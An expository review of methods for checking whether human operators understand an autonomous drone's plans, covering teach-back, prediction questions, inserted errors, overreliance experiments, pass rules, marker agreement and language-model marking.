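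Even with notice, operators may treat a real fault as part of the exercise. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who meet threats only through projection may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no fictional threat. An operator who asks whether a strange plan is a test, and hears that it isn't, could make the same mistake. The right response is to stop the plan and investigate, and operators should practise doing so.

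#### How many errors a fair score requires

European rules require extra training for screeners whose projection scores fall below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff based on their scores. It therefore matters how much of the difference between people's scores is due to luck. Buser and colleagues measured the scores' reliability, which is the share of the variation that comes from real differences between people. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication, but at least 0.8 is advisable if the score has consequences for the person.

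About 100 projected threats per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7 while the average detection rate was below 90 per cent. A reliability of 0.8 required an average of 214. As detection rates rose, screeners' scores became more alike, so it took more projected threats to tell the screeners apart. By the last six months, a reliability of 0.7 required 189.

Few operators will ever see that many altered plans. An operator who approves ten plans a day, with 2.9 per cent of them altered, would need 345 working days to see 100. The exact number needed may differ for plans, but two or three hidden errors are too few to judge an operator's general ability to detect faults. Results from many operators are more useful. If half of them miss the same fault, the display or the briefing probably needs to change.

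### When an agent's advice is sometimes wrong

Screeners look for objects, while operators have to notice when a plan doesn't make sense in the circumstances. Experiments on human-machine teaming come closer to the operator's task, because researchers make an agent give bad advice at chosen moments and record whether people follow it. Most of these experiments test whether a more informative display helps, but they also show how people respond to inserted errors.

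#### The IMPACT experiments

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment from IMPACT, a US military research project on helping one person manage several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a first-choice plan and a second-choice plan. Each participant completed three blocks of eight missions, each block with a different level of transparency. In three of every eight missions, the agent's first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as intelligence or what the commander wanted.

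The agent's mistakes resembled those an operator is there to catch. A plan could be sensible given what the agent knew and still be wrong, as the search drone's plan would be if the fog moved. When the display was more transparent, people performed better and trusted the agent more. They did not take longer to respond or report a heavier workload, whereas in earlier research transparency had increased both.

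*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) continued this work with a task in which participants defended a base using a mixed team of vehicles. Here too, participants used the agent's advice more accurately when the agent was more transparent, without deciding more slowly or having a heavier workload.

#### Agent reasoning and complacency

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two US Army experiments that tested whether an explanation stops people from accepting bad advice too readily. Each experiment had 60 participants, mostly young adults recruited through a university. They supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles with help from RoboLeader, the planning agent, while also watching camera feeds for threats and answering questions about the situation.

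Each participant completed three missions of about 30 minutes. RoboLeader suggested a change of route six times per mission, and two of those suggestions were wrong. To recognise the wrong ones, participants had to notice messages from their commander, such as a report that a hazard on the original route had cleared. One group saw only the suggestions, a second also saw RoboLeader's reasons, and a third saw both, plus how old the information behind the reasons was.

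In the first experiment, the map showed hazards only on the current route. In the second, it also showed hazards on the proposed route, and the fuller explanations included how much weight RoboLeader had given each hazard. The table gives the average number of mistakes per person across all three missions.

| What RoboLeader provided | Experiment 1: bad advice accepted (out of 6) | Experiment 1: good advice rejected (out of 12) | Experiment 2: bad advice accepted (out of 6) | Experiment 2: good advice rejected (out of 12) |
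|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 3.75 |
| Suggestion and reasons | 1.15 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 3.80 |
| Suggestion, reasons and age of information | 2.65 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 3.10 |

In the first experiment, giving reasons cut the share of bad suggestions that people accepted from more than half to less than a fifth. Without reasons, six of the 20 people accepted every bad suggestion. But adding the age of the information removed most of the benefit. Wright and colleagues suggest that this detail was ambiguous because nobody had told participants how to use it, and that this encouraged them to accept the agent's suggestions.

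In the second experiment, the explanations did not significantly change how much bad advice people accepted. People who saw only the suggestions already caught most of the errors, probably because the map showed them enough to judge the routes themselves. An operator who knows where the fog is may likewise need less explanation from the planner to spot a bad route.

Participants in the second experiment caught more of the errors than those in the first, but they also rejected more of the good suggestions (between a quarter and a third, compared with less than a tenth). A check that counted only caught errors would have rated them more highly, even though they made fewer correct decisions overall (about 13 out of 18, compared with group averages of between 14 and 16 in the first experiment). The comparison is imperfect because different people took part and the second task, which involved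 comparing two routes, was probably harder. Still, more information about hazards seems to have made people more suspicious of good advice as well as bad.

Catching more errors did not necessarily mean understanding more. Explanations did not significantly improve participants' answers to comprehension questions in either experiment, even though reasons greatly reduced the number of bad suggestions that people accepted in the first experiment. Some missed errors may also have had nothing to do with understanding, for example if people overlooked the commander's message while watching the cameras. It is therefore worth asking operators who miss an inserted error what they saw and why they approved the plan.

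The time an operator takes to accept bad advice can also help explain the mistake. Among people who had the agent's reasons, those who accepted bad advice took an average of 6 seconds in the first experiment and 14 seconds in the second. Wright and colleagues interpret quick acceptance as a possible sign of complacency and slow acceptance as more likely a genuine error of judgement. But these averages come from only 11 and 12 people, and participants in the second experiment had more to read, so time alone is not enough to determine why someone made a mistake.

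The trust ratings suggest that losing trust is not always harmful. In the first experiment, the group that caught the most bad advice gave RoboLeader the lowest average trust score, and the group that also saw the age of the information gave it the highest. RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time, so some distrust was reasonable. Inserting errors into a good planner's work, however, could make operators distrust the planner for mistakes it didn't make.

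#### What later experiments found

Later work suggests that a better explanation often makes people more willing to accept good advice without helping them reject bad advice. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports an experiment in which 131 students each completed 200 missions. In each mission, the student saw which of two unmanned vehicles the software recommended, then chose one. The recommendation was wrong a quarter of the time, because the software had overlooked a relevant condition, such as rain, or miscalculated its effect.

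The researchers had warned participants that the software was "only reasonably reliable" and might not always recommend the best plan. A more detailed display showed which conditions the software had considered and how it had adjusted its figures, so participants could compare its working with the conditions on the map. With this display, participants accepted more good recommendations, decided faster and reported a lower workload, but they were no better at rejecting bad recommendations. The paper also cites a 2021 experiment in which greater transparency led people to accept more bad advice.

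Half of the participants also saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation, which they knew meant 90 or 60 per cent. When the software was less confident, people rejected more bad recommendations but also more good ones, so their decisions were no more accurate overall. Warning an operator that a particular plan may contain a fault could have a similar effect, which is another reason to attach the warning to some sound plans too.

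Telling people to be more careful may not help. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants were told to take their time and check the display carefully if they were trusting the software too much or too little. This feedback did not improve their use of the software's advice, but a more transparent display did. After an operator misses an inserted error, showing them the fault and how they could have found it is probably more useful than reminding them to concentrate.

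Despite the positive results, Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi could not conclude from a meta-analysis of ten studies that transparency improves task performance on average. An organisation that redesigns its display to help operators catch errors should therefore test the new display with altered plans, and count both the bad plans operators reject and the good ones they accept.

How often the errors occur can change how people behave. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024) explains that people tend to reject good advice from software that is often wrong and accept bad advice from software that is usually right. In the experiment, a more transparent display made people less likely to reject good advice from the less reliable software, but did not stop them from accepting bad advice when the software was highly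 reliable.

This makes it hard to apply laboratory results to daily work. The agents in these experiments were wrong in a quarter to three-eighths of cases, far more often than would be acceptable in a working planner. An operator who catches most of the faults in a training session where a third of the plans are bad may catch a much smaller share when only one plan in a thousand is bad. Inserting errors that often in daily work would make it harder for operators to forget that errors occur, but it would also give them a reason to reject sound plans. The low rate that airports use is a more sensible starting point for routine checks, and frequent errors are better kept for training sessions where operators know that many of the plans are faulty.

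## Experiments that compare the methods

An operator can accurately restate a bad plan without seeing that it is bad. Suppose the search plan tells the operator to check the fog when the drone reaches B. An operator who explains this correctly passes the teach-back, but the drone may still fly into a fog bank. Another operator might reject a plan with a 15 per cent battery threshold because the flight home uses 20 per cent. Comparing those two numbers doesn't require understanding the rest of the plan, so the same operator could still wrongly believe that the drone hovers when it loses its link.

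| Method | What success shows | What it can miss | Example from the search plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teach-back | The operator can put the whole plan into words, including parts nobody asked about | Faults in the plan, and consequences the operator has never worked out | Accurately explains a plan in which the fog check comes too late |
| Prediction and what-if questions | The operator can work out what the plan leads to in a particular situation | Wrong beliefs about other situations, and whether the operator would object to the result | Correctly says that the drone will fly into B, then approves the plan |
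| Inserted errors | The operator notices a fault without being told where it is | Anything in the plan unrelated to the fault | Rejects a plan with a 15% battery threshold but expects the drone to hover without a link |

An operator could therefore do well on one check and badly on another. Few experiments have measured how often this happens. The most relevant ones tested people reviewing an agent's finished work, learning a robot's habits or correcting a writing assistant.

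### Describing an agent's work and judging it

In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked twenty regular users of AI agents to watch replays of office tasks, such as screening CVs and sorting customer reviews, and both describe what the agent had done and judge whether it had done it properly. Every replay contained a mistake. In some, the agent had failed to follow its instructions. In others, the agent had followed instructions that were wrong, and had posted the irrelevant news articles to a team chat instead of the relevant ones.

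In half the sessions, participants had a chat window with a checklist of steps and the agent's final output. In the other half, they could also open a diagram of the agent's work and inspect each step's inputs and outputs. They first judged whether the agent had completed the task, then described its steps and answered questions about how it had organised the work.

| Result | Chat only | Chat and diagram |
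|---|---|---|
| Share of the steps participants named that were correct | 95% | 98% |
| Share of the agent's main steps that participants named | 78% | 94% |
| Questions about the process answered correctly | 57% | 82% |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.88 | 4.47 |
| Sessions with a correct judgement of the agent's work | 7 of 23 | 15 of 23 |

With only the chat window, people gave largely accurate and fairly complete accounts of the agent's work, but misjudged it in 16 of 23 sessions. A listener checking only the main steps would have accepted many of these accounts. In one task, the agent read the customer reviews already in a spreadsheet but didn't use them to filter out duplicates. All five people who had only the chat window missed this, as did four of the six who had the diagram. A person could truthfully say that the agent read the old reviews, classified the new ones and updated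 the spreadsheet, yet not notice that the agent never compared the new reviews with the old ones.

The questions about the process revealed more gaps than the list of steps did, which is a reason to follow a teach-back with specific questions. The diagram improved both descriptions and judgements, so the two abilities are probably related, but Wu and colleagues do not report whether the people who described the work best also judged it best.

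Comparing sources also seems to have helped. Participants judged correctly in 17 of the 23 sessions where they checked one source against another, such as the instructions against the output, but in only one of the ten where they just looked at the output. They chose how to review the work, so the more careful people may have done more comparing. Still, it would be easy to give an operator the mission briefing during a check and ask where the plan departs from it.

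The experiment could not measure false alarms because every replay contained a mistake. A participant who rejected all the agent's work would have had a perfect score. The participants also reviewed finished work, so they had an output to inspect, whereas an operator approving a plan has only the plan and their knowledge of the mission.

### Learning a robot's rules from wrong examples

Rithika Narayan's Carnegie Mellon thesis, *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (May 2025), comes closest to comparing all three methods. It draws on classroom research on erroneous examples.

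In a 2012 study that Narayan describes, Bruce McLaren and colleagues taught decimals to middle-school pupils. One group solved word problems, while a second group saw the same kind of problem with a wrong answer, then explained and corrected the mistake. The researchers based the wrong answers on common misconceptions, such as the belief that 0.34 is greater than 0.9 because it has more digits. The second group did better on a later test.

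According to Narayan, erroneous examples usually help pupils in later tests rather than immediately, and pupils who already know the subject well tend to gain more. If the same is true of operators, someone who has flown the search drone for a year should learn more from a faulty plan than someone new to the drone.

#### How the experiment worked

Narayan recruited 39 people online, aged 21 to 77, to learn how two simulated robots choose their routes. One was a taxi that carried a package across a small grid. It lost a point for each move and extra points for crossing mud, but gained points for passing through a recharging station. The other robot crossed a larger grid and could pick up a skateboard, which reduced the points it lost per move. Participants had to infer these trade-offs from demonstrations. Coloured shapes represented mud and recharging stations so that participants could not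 rely on what they knew about real ones.

After some demonstrations, participants saw a new map. What they did next depended on their group:

- **Prediction:** 14 people marked the route they expected the robot to take.
- **Self-explanation:** 13 people marked the route and explained their reasoning in writing.
- **Erroneous examples:** 12 people saw a wrong route, explained why it was wrong, then marked the right route and explained that too.

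The wrong routes were common mistakes from an earlier study that used the same lessons. In one, the taxi cut through mud to reach the package, as it would if the penalty for mud were smaller than the penalty for two extra moves. Participants in every group who marked a wrong route then saw the correct one beside it. All participants took a prediction test at the end of the lesson, and 30 of them took a second test 24 to 36 hours later.

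#### What the results support

Narayan expected the people who corrected errors to do best and those who only made predictions to do worst. The groups did not differ significantly on any measure. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least as large as those observed if the methods were equally good.

| Measure compared across the three groups | p-value |
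|---|---|
| Correct routes, immediate test | 0.53 |
| Correct routes, later test | 0.87 |
| Points lost through poor routes, immediate test | 0.70 |
| Points lost through poor routes, later test | 0.93 |
| Change in correct routes between tests | 0.59 |
| Change in points lost between tests | 0.23 |
| How far participants felt the lessons improved their understanding | 0.25 |
| How taxing they found the learning | 0.35 |

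Narayan nevertheless writes in the abstract that the findings suggest better retention in the group that explained their reasoning and the group that saw wrong examples. This claim is based on changes between the two tests: the average number of correct routes rose in both groups and fell in the prediction group. But with p-values of 0.59 and 0.23, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Points lost fell most in the self-explanation group, but only eight of its 13 members came back for the later test. The data therefore do not establish any benefit for retention.

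They don't establish that the methods work equally well either, because the groups were too small. As a rule of thumb, a comparison of two groups has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference if each group contains about this many people:

people per group ≈ 16 ÷ d²

With 13 people per group, the difference between the groups (d) would have to be about 1.1 standard deviations to be detected. That is twice the average gain of 0.55 that Bisra and colleagues found for self-explanation. Detecting a gain of 0.55 would take about 53 people per group. Narayan estimates that a larger study would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

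Two features of the design may also have narrowed the differences. The prediction group saw the right answer after every mistake, so it was already being taught well. Some people in the other groups wrote brief or nonsensical explanations, which a listener in a teach-back would have questioned.

People's written explanations were more informative than their group assignments. Two coders sorted 363 explanations by the kind of reasoning they contained. Fifteen of the 25 people who gave explanations mostly weighed the robot's costs and rewards, for example by considering whether a recharging station was worth the detour. They generally predicted routes better than people who said they were copying a demonstration or who only restated the robot's goal. The other ten people were spread over four categories, so this result is only suggestive. Still, it supports asking for reasons in a teach-back,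 since an operator who says "It goes to B last because that's the plan" has not shown that they could predict a different order on a foggier day.

These results don't show whether practice with erroneous examples helps people notice errors, because the participants knew that every example was wrong and both tests asked them to predict routes.

### Making people think before they decide

Any of the three methods might help simply by making an operator stop and think. Clinicians have long used cognitive forcing functions for this purpose, including checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and instructions to rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to decisions made with AI.

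In one experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that had a similar flavour but fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but in a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the ingredient that needed replacing. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away, in some cases with a note of how confident the AI was. Others were given forcing functions, which required them to make their own choice first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

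| Result | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and a forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to replace, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's choice of ingredient when it was wrong | not applicable | 64% | 48% |

The forcing functions reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who worked without it. The forcing functions also did not significantly improve performance across all the meals. Since the AI was wrong a quarter of the time, the averages imply that when it was right, people found the right ingredient in about 72 per cent of meals without a forcing function and 67 per cent with one. The forcing functions seem to have made people more accurate when the AI was wrong and slightly less accurate when it was right. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues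 (2023) interpret the result similarly in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*.

The three forcing functions did not differ significantly in their effects. A 30-second wait might therefore help as much as a question, and researchers testing comprehension checks have to rule that out before they attribute any benefit to the check itself.

Forcing functions also helped some people more than others. Among participants who enjoyed demanding mental work, the share who followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient fell from 77 to 57 per cent. Among the rest, it fell from 50 to 37 per cent, which was not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, people tended to perform worse with the versions they trusted and liked more, so an organisation that chose a check based on operators' preferences could easily choose a weak one.

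Buçinca and colleagues identify a problem with prediction questions in particular. Asking people to predict what an algorithm will do forces them to pay attention to it, so they may do better on such a test than when they use the algorithm to make real decisions. An operator who correctly predicts where the search drone will go after losing its link might never think about the link when approving an ordinary plan while busy.

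Vasconcelos and colleagues offer an explanation for this gap, arguing that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of being right. In their five studies, 731 participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to verify. Overreliance also fell when a correct answer earned more money. An operator who passes a comprehension check and later approves a bad plan may therefore have understood the plan but decided that looking for faults wasn't worth the effort.

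### Prompts about assumptions and what-if prompts

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing functions on plans. In an online experiment, 214 people each reviewed five pieces of AI-assisted writing, including a report on reviews of a productivity app, council minutes and a news summary. For each piece, they saw the AI's four- to six-step plan and a draft based on it.

Three of the five plans contained an error that carried over into the draft. The plan for the app report had a step that highlighted only positive reviews, although many users had complained. The plan for the minutes left out an essential step, and the plan for the news summary included irrelevant steps. Nobody told participants which plans were faulty, but they knew that good feedback could earn them a bonus.

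Participants rated how ready the plan and draft were, answered any prompts, then rated them again and wrote feedback. The prompts differed between groups:

| Group | People | What they had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 45 | Choose at least one step and identify the assumption behind it, from two suggestions or in their own words |
| What-if | 50 | Choose the most critical step and write what would happen if it failed or changed |
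| Both | 59 | Answer the assumption prompts, then the what-if prompts |
| No prompt | 60 | Click a button to proceed |

Ghosh and colleagues counted a response as overreliance if the feedback accepted a plan or draft that contained an error. Overreliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.008, corrected for multiple comparisons). Neither group differed significantly from people who had no prompt.

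The abstract states that assumption prompts "most effectively reduced overreliance", which overstates this result. Overreliance was lower with assumption prompts than with what-if prompts, but that could be because assumption prompts reduce it, because what-if prompts increase it, or both. People who answered both kinds of prompt did not differ significantly in overreliance from people who had no prompt.

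The prompts did not significantly change how demanding participants found the tasks overall. People who answered both kinds of prompt rated them more helpful than did those who answered only one, even though combining them brought no clear benefit. Ghosh and colleagues write that users found what-if prompts more helpful than assumption prompts, but the difference in the online ratings was not significant. In separate interviews with 12 people who had tried both kinds, six preferred the assumption prompts and four preferred the what-if prompts.

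#### Why the prompts were not comprehension checks

The prompts forced participants to think but did not test their understanding, because there were no right or wrong answers. Someone could choose an unimportant step, write "No impact" and move on without showing whether they understood the plan. Participants also reported in a questionnaire how well they understood each plan, but only before they saw the prompts, so their answers could not show any improvement.

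The weak result for what-if prompts is not a reason to drop what-if questions from a check on operators. In a check, the question's author chooses the situation, knows the answer and corrects mistakes, whereas participants in this experiment chose the step themselves and could easily have picked one unrelated to the error. People who answered assumption prompts looked at more than one step on average, which gave them more chances to find the error.

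The interviews suggest how an assumption prompt can help. One participant skimmed the draft of the app report and was unsure how to start checking it. When asked about assumptions, the participant went back to a step in the plan and noticed that it seemed to depend on information missing from the task. An operator could find a similar gap in the search plan by asking what the drone must know about the fog before it leaves C.

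An exercise can make people think and test their thinking at the same time. *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (2024) describes software for people learning to program. In one technique, Lead-and-Reveal, learners say in their own words what the next step of a program should do before they see its code. A language model checks the answer and offers a hint or points out a missing detail. According to Ghosh and colleagues, this was the most effective technique in that research. An autonomous system could present its plan in the same way, one step at a time, with the operator saying what should come next before seeing it.

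#### A contradiction in the accuracy results

Ghosh and colleagues also measured accuracy, the share of responses that correctly recognised an error or its absence. In the raw data, the assumptions group was the most accurate and the what-if group the least, and the difference was significant (p = 0.04). They then fitted a mixed-effects model, which accounts for each person completing several tasks and for some tasks being harder than others. The model's results reversed the order of the groups, but Ghosh and colleagues describe them as consistent with the raw data.

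| Group | Rank in the raw data | Accuracy reported from the model | Accuracy if the model was predicting wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Most accurate | 33% | 67% |
| Both | Second | 42% | 58% |
| No prompt | Third | 52% | 48% |
| What-if | Least accurate | 58% | 42% |

The most likely explanation is that someone coded wrong answers as right ones when preparing the data for the model, which would make its "accuracy" an error rate. The effect of the tasks is also reversed. In the raw data, people were less accurate on the three plans with errors, but in the model they were more accurate on them. In an appendix, Ghosh and colleagues interpret the low figure for the assumptions group as a lower chance of "incorrectly detecting" whether there was an error, which makes sense only if the figure is an error rate.

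A genuine statistical adjustment is much less likely to have caused the reversal. All the groups did the same five tasks and scored similarly on the questionnaires about thinking style and experience with AI, so the differences a model could adjust for were too small to turn the best group into the worst.

If the coding was reversed, the model strengthens the case for assumption prompts. With these prompts, the odds of a wrong answer would be 0.45 times the odds with no prompt (p = 0.002). But the appendix also gives a p-value of 0.33 for the same comparison, after correcting for comparisons between several pairs of groups. The correction could not explain this difference, because four groups make six pairs, and even multiplying 0.002 by six gives only 0.012.

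Until Ghosh and colleagues clarify this, the model should not count as evidence for or against the prompts. The raw comparisons make differences look more certain than they are, because they treat several answers from one person as if they came from different people.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to compare teach-back to inserted errors among trained operators. The studies above involved online volunteers and regular users of AI tools, and none included a teach-back in which a listener corrected the explanation and asked for it again. An organisation choosing between the methods therefore relies mostly on the reasoning behind them.

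An experiment that filled this gap could use the search drone and a simulator:

1. Everyone learns to supervise the drone and reviews a few sound plans.
2. The researchers randomly assign operators to five groups. Before approving each of several practice plans, one group does a teach-back, one answers prediction questions and one looks for inserted errors. A fourth group rereads the plan for the same length of time, and a fifth approves it straight away.
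3. A day later, everyone reviews 40 new plans without any check. Eight contain a fault. Operators approve or reject each plan and give a reason.
4. Everyone then supervises simulated flights in which something goes wrong, such as a lost link over C, and decides whether to intervene.
5. The researchers repeat the last two steps a month later with new plans and flights.

Comparison with the group that rereads the plan would show whether a check does more than slow people down. Steps 3 and 4 are both needed because each method trains people for a different kind of test. Operators who have practised finding inserted errors would have an advantage if the only test were finding more of them, and those who have answered prediction questions might do better once the drone is in the air. Researchers can use the 32 sound plans to count false alarms.

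To detect a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, the experiment would need about 64 operators in each group, or 320 across all five. Few organisations employ that many, but several could run the experiment together, or researchers could drop the group that approves plans straight away and recruit 256. Vasconcelos and colleagues' findings about rewards suggest that paying operators for correct decisions would help keep them from treating the plans as a game.

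This design would show which method teaches operators most. Finding out which method best identifies operators who do not understand the plan would require a different experiment. Every operator would take all three checks, each on a different plan and in varying order, with no corrections until the end. The researchers would then see which score best predicted the operator's decisions on new plans and flights. About 85 operators would be enough to detect a moderate correlation of 0.3 between one check and later decisions, but showing that one check predicts better than another would take many more. Each operator would also have to review far more than eight faulty plans, or luck would obscure the differences between operators.

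The researchers would have to decide how to score the explanations. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) notes that there is no standard way to assess whether someone understands what a robot is trying to achieve, and proposes using four measures side by side. One is a free explanation, scored as the number of points in both the person's account and the correct one, divided by the number in either. An operator who gave five of the search plan's six items correctly and added one false one would score five out of seven. False items lower the score as well as missing ones, which matters because a fluent operator may fill a gap with something that sounds right.

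Also, the checks may not all measure the same thing. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review, describes a study by Sanneman and Shah of how well an agent's rewards matched people's goals. Their analysis found two factors, which they called "feature alignment" and "policy alignment". The study examined agreement between people and agents, not comprehension. But if knowing a system's priorities is similarly distinct from knowing what it will do, an operator could explain the search drone's priorities well and still be wrong about where it will fly, and a combined score would hide the problem.

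## Scoring the answers and deciding who passes

At the end of a check, the listener has a list of answers marked right, wrong, missing or vague. An organisation should decide in advance which results allow the plan to run, because a listener who is in a hurry to launch can easily find a reason to overlook one bad answer.

### One teach-back under two pass rules

In the search drone example, the operator's first explanation covered five of the six items correctly, but for the sixth said only that the drone "follows its lost-link procedure". A second operator might explain the lost-link rule perfectly but think the search is for a car and the height limit is 100 metres.

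| Item | Critical? | First operator | Second operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Goal | No | Right | Wrong |
| 2. Order and reason | Yes | Right | Right |
| 3. Change of course | Yes | Right | Right |
| 4. Lost link | Yes | Vague | Right |
| 5. Limit | No | Right | Wrong |
| 6. Operator's task | Yes | Right | Right |
| Total | | 5 of 6 (83%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Result if the pass mark is 80% | | Pass | Fail |
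| Result if every critical item must be right | | Fail | Pass |

If the total score decided who passes, the drone could fly under an operator who expects it to hover, while an operator whose mistakes don't affect the flight would fail. Counting critical items double doesn't help, because the first operator would still score 8 out of 10.

Examiners can use a compensatory score, which is a total in which good answers can make up for bad ones, or a conjunctive rule, which requires a pass in every part. According to *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals*, teachers in healthcare often believe strongly in the conjunctive rule, although compensatory scores tend to be more reliable. A single slip can fail someone under a conjunctive rule but has less effect on a total across many questions. If operators who understand the plan have a 3 per cent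 chance of misspeaking on each critical item, about 11 per cent of them will fail a conjunctive check with four such items and 26 per cent will fail one with ten. The list of critical items should therefore be short, and the listener should ask a follow-up question before recording a failure.

*The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components* (Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger, 2015) estimates how well a conjunctive rule worked for 147 medical students in Heidelberg, who had to pass two written exams and a practical one. Its statistical model used the reliability of each exam to separate students' true ability from luck. Under this model, the rule would fail 82 per cent of the students who were below standard in at least one subject. But so few students were below standard that they would make up only 36 per cent of those who failed.

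The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) combines both rules when it licenses reactor operators. Under the NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (2021), an applicant must get every critical step right to pass a task, and must pass at least 80 per cent of the tasks. Examiners may also fail an applicant who completes a task correctly but then gives answers that show a severe lack of understanding. In the simulator test, an applicant who makes more than one critical error fails. The NRC's *NUREG-1021 Revision 12 Training on Changes* (2021) adds that an examiner may recommend failing an applicant for a single error with serious safety consequences, if headquarters agrees.

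A check on whether operators understand a plan can be stricter and allow no critical errors, because it covers a few facts about one mission rather than a whole job. Other parts of the NRC standards apply more directly. An applicant who misses a critical step can still pass the task by going back and doing it correctly, if the delay has not harmed the plant. In the simulator, though, an error counts against the applicant even if a crewmate corrects it. In a teach-back, operators should likewise get credit only for corrections they make themselves.

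The standards also require clear limits for critical tasks. "Start the pump if pressure falls below 1,400 psi" is a poor test because an applicant could wait until the pressure reached zero and still comply. An answer key needs similar limits. Its author might accept "about a minute" for the search drone's 60-second wait but reject "a few minutes", since the drone could be most of the way home by then.

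### How far two markers agree

Two people can use the same key and still mark an answer differently, especially if it is vague. To find out how often this happens, an organisation can have them mark the same answers separately. In this invented example, markers A and B have each judged 100 operators' answers on the lost-link rule:

| | B: right | B: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: right | 70 | 10 | 80 |
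| A: wrong | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 answers, which sounds good. But if each had marked 80 per cent of the answers right at random, they would have agreed on 68 per cent of them by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining agreement they achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

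Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the scale used in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), 0.21 to 0.40 is fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 good, and anything higher very good. The low value here reflects a serious problem. B accepted half of the answers that A marked wrong, so whether those operators pass depends on which of them scores the answers. For comparison, the two coders in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* gave the same label to 78 per cent of the 72 explanations they both read, for a kappa of 0.63.

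Kappa can mislead when almost every answer gets the same mark. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight people used a checklist to rate extracts from medical records. On one item they agreed 97 per cent of the time, yet kappa was only 0.027, because nearly all the ratings were the same and chance would have produced almost as much agreement. The same could happen with a good briefing that nearly every operator understands. It is therefore best to report the whole table, as Möltner and colleagues recommend for pass/fail decisions, and to examine the answers that only one marker rejected. Adding those answers to the key, with a ruling on each, should make later marking more consistent.

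### Language models as markers

A language model can mark an explanation in seconds. The study closest to a teach-back is *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026), which used 1,200 conversations in which high-school students explained their mathematical reasoning to a chatbot. Three experts judged each student against one or two criteria, for 2,100 decisions in total. Agreement among the experts, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.71 to 0.91 depending on the criterion. Six language models matched the experts' majority verdict in 88 to 93 per cent of decisions, with kappas from 0.68 to 0.82.

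Students met the criterion in only a quarter of these decisions, so a model that always answered "not met" would have been right 75 per cent of the time. Operators will probably meet it in most cases. If 90 per cent of their answers are right, a model that accepts everything is 90 per cent accurate but never catches a wrong belief. Anyone testing a machine marker should therefore report how many wrong answers it accepts, separately from its overall accuracy.

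Burleigh also asked three of the smaller models how likely each of their judgements was to be correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 was usually more confident in its correct judgements than in its wrong ones, and less confident about answers that had divided the experts. An organisation could have a person review the answers that such a model is unsure about. This would not work with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which gave only three different confidence values, nearly all close to certainty.

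A model that gives the same mark every time can still be wrong. Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, had four models mark 122 patient case summaries written by medical students. Claude Sonnet 4 gave almost identical marks in five runs, but with the best prompt it matched the experts only 71 per cent of the time. The other models ranged from 60 to 77 per cent. All four are well behind the models of late 2026, so these figures are probably out of date. The four models agreed with the experts more often on yes-or-no items than on three-level items, which is a reason to ask a model whether an operator stated each fact instead of asking it for a grade.

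Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, found that every model they tested marked the weakest work too high and the strongest too low. The models also gave more credit for features of the language than human markers did. Both biases would raise the grade of a fluent operator who has misunderstood the plan.

In *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026), the models' essay scores also bunched in the middle. To correct this, the researchers combined the scores with essay length and used 100 human-marked essays to convert the result to the human scale. Agreement with human markers then reached 0.758 on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily, about the same as between two humans (0.745). But essay length alone, converted in a similar way, predicted human marks better than any of the models did. A check on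 operators should not use length in its scoring, because a long explanation can be wrong about the lost link.

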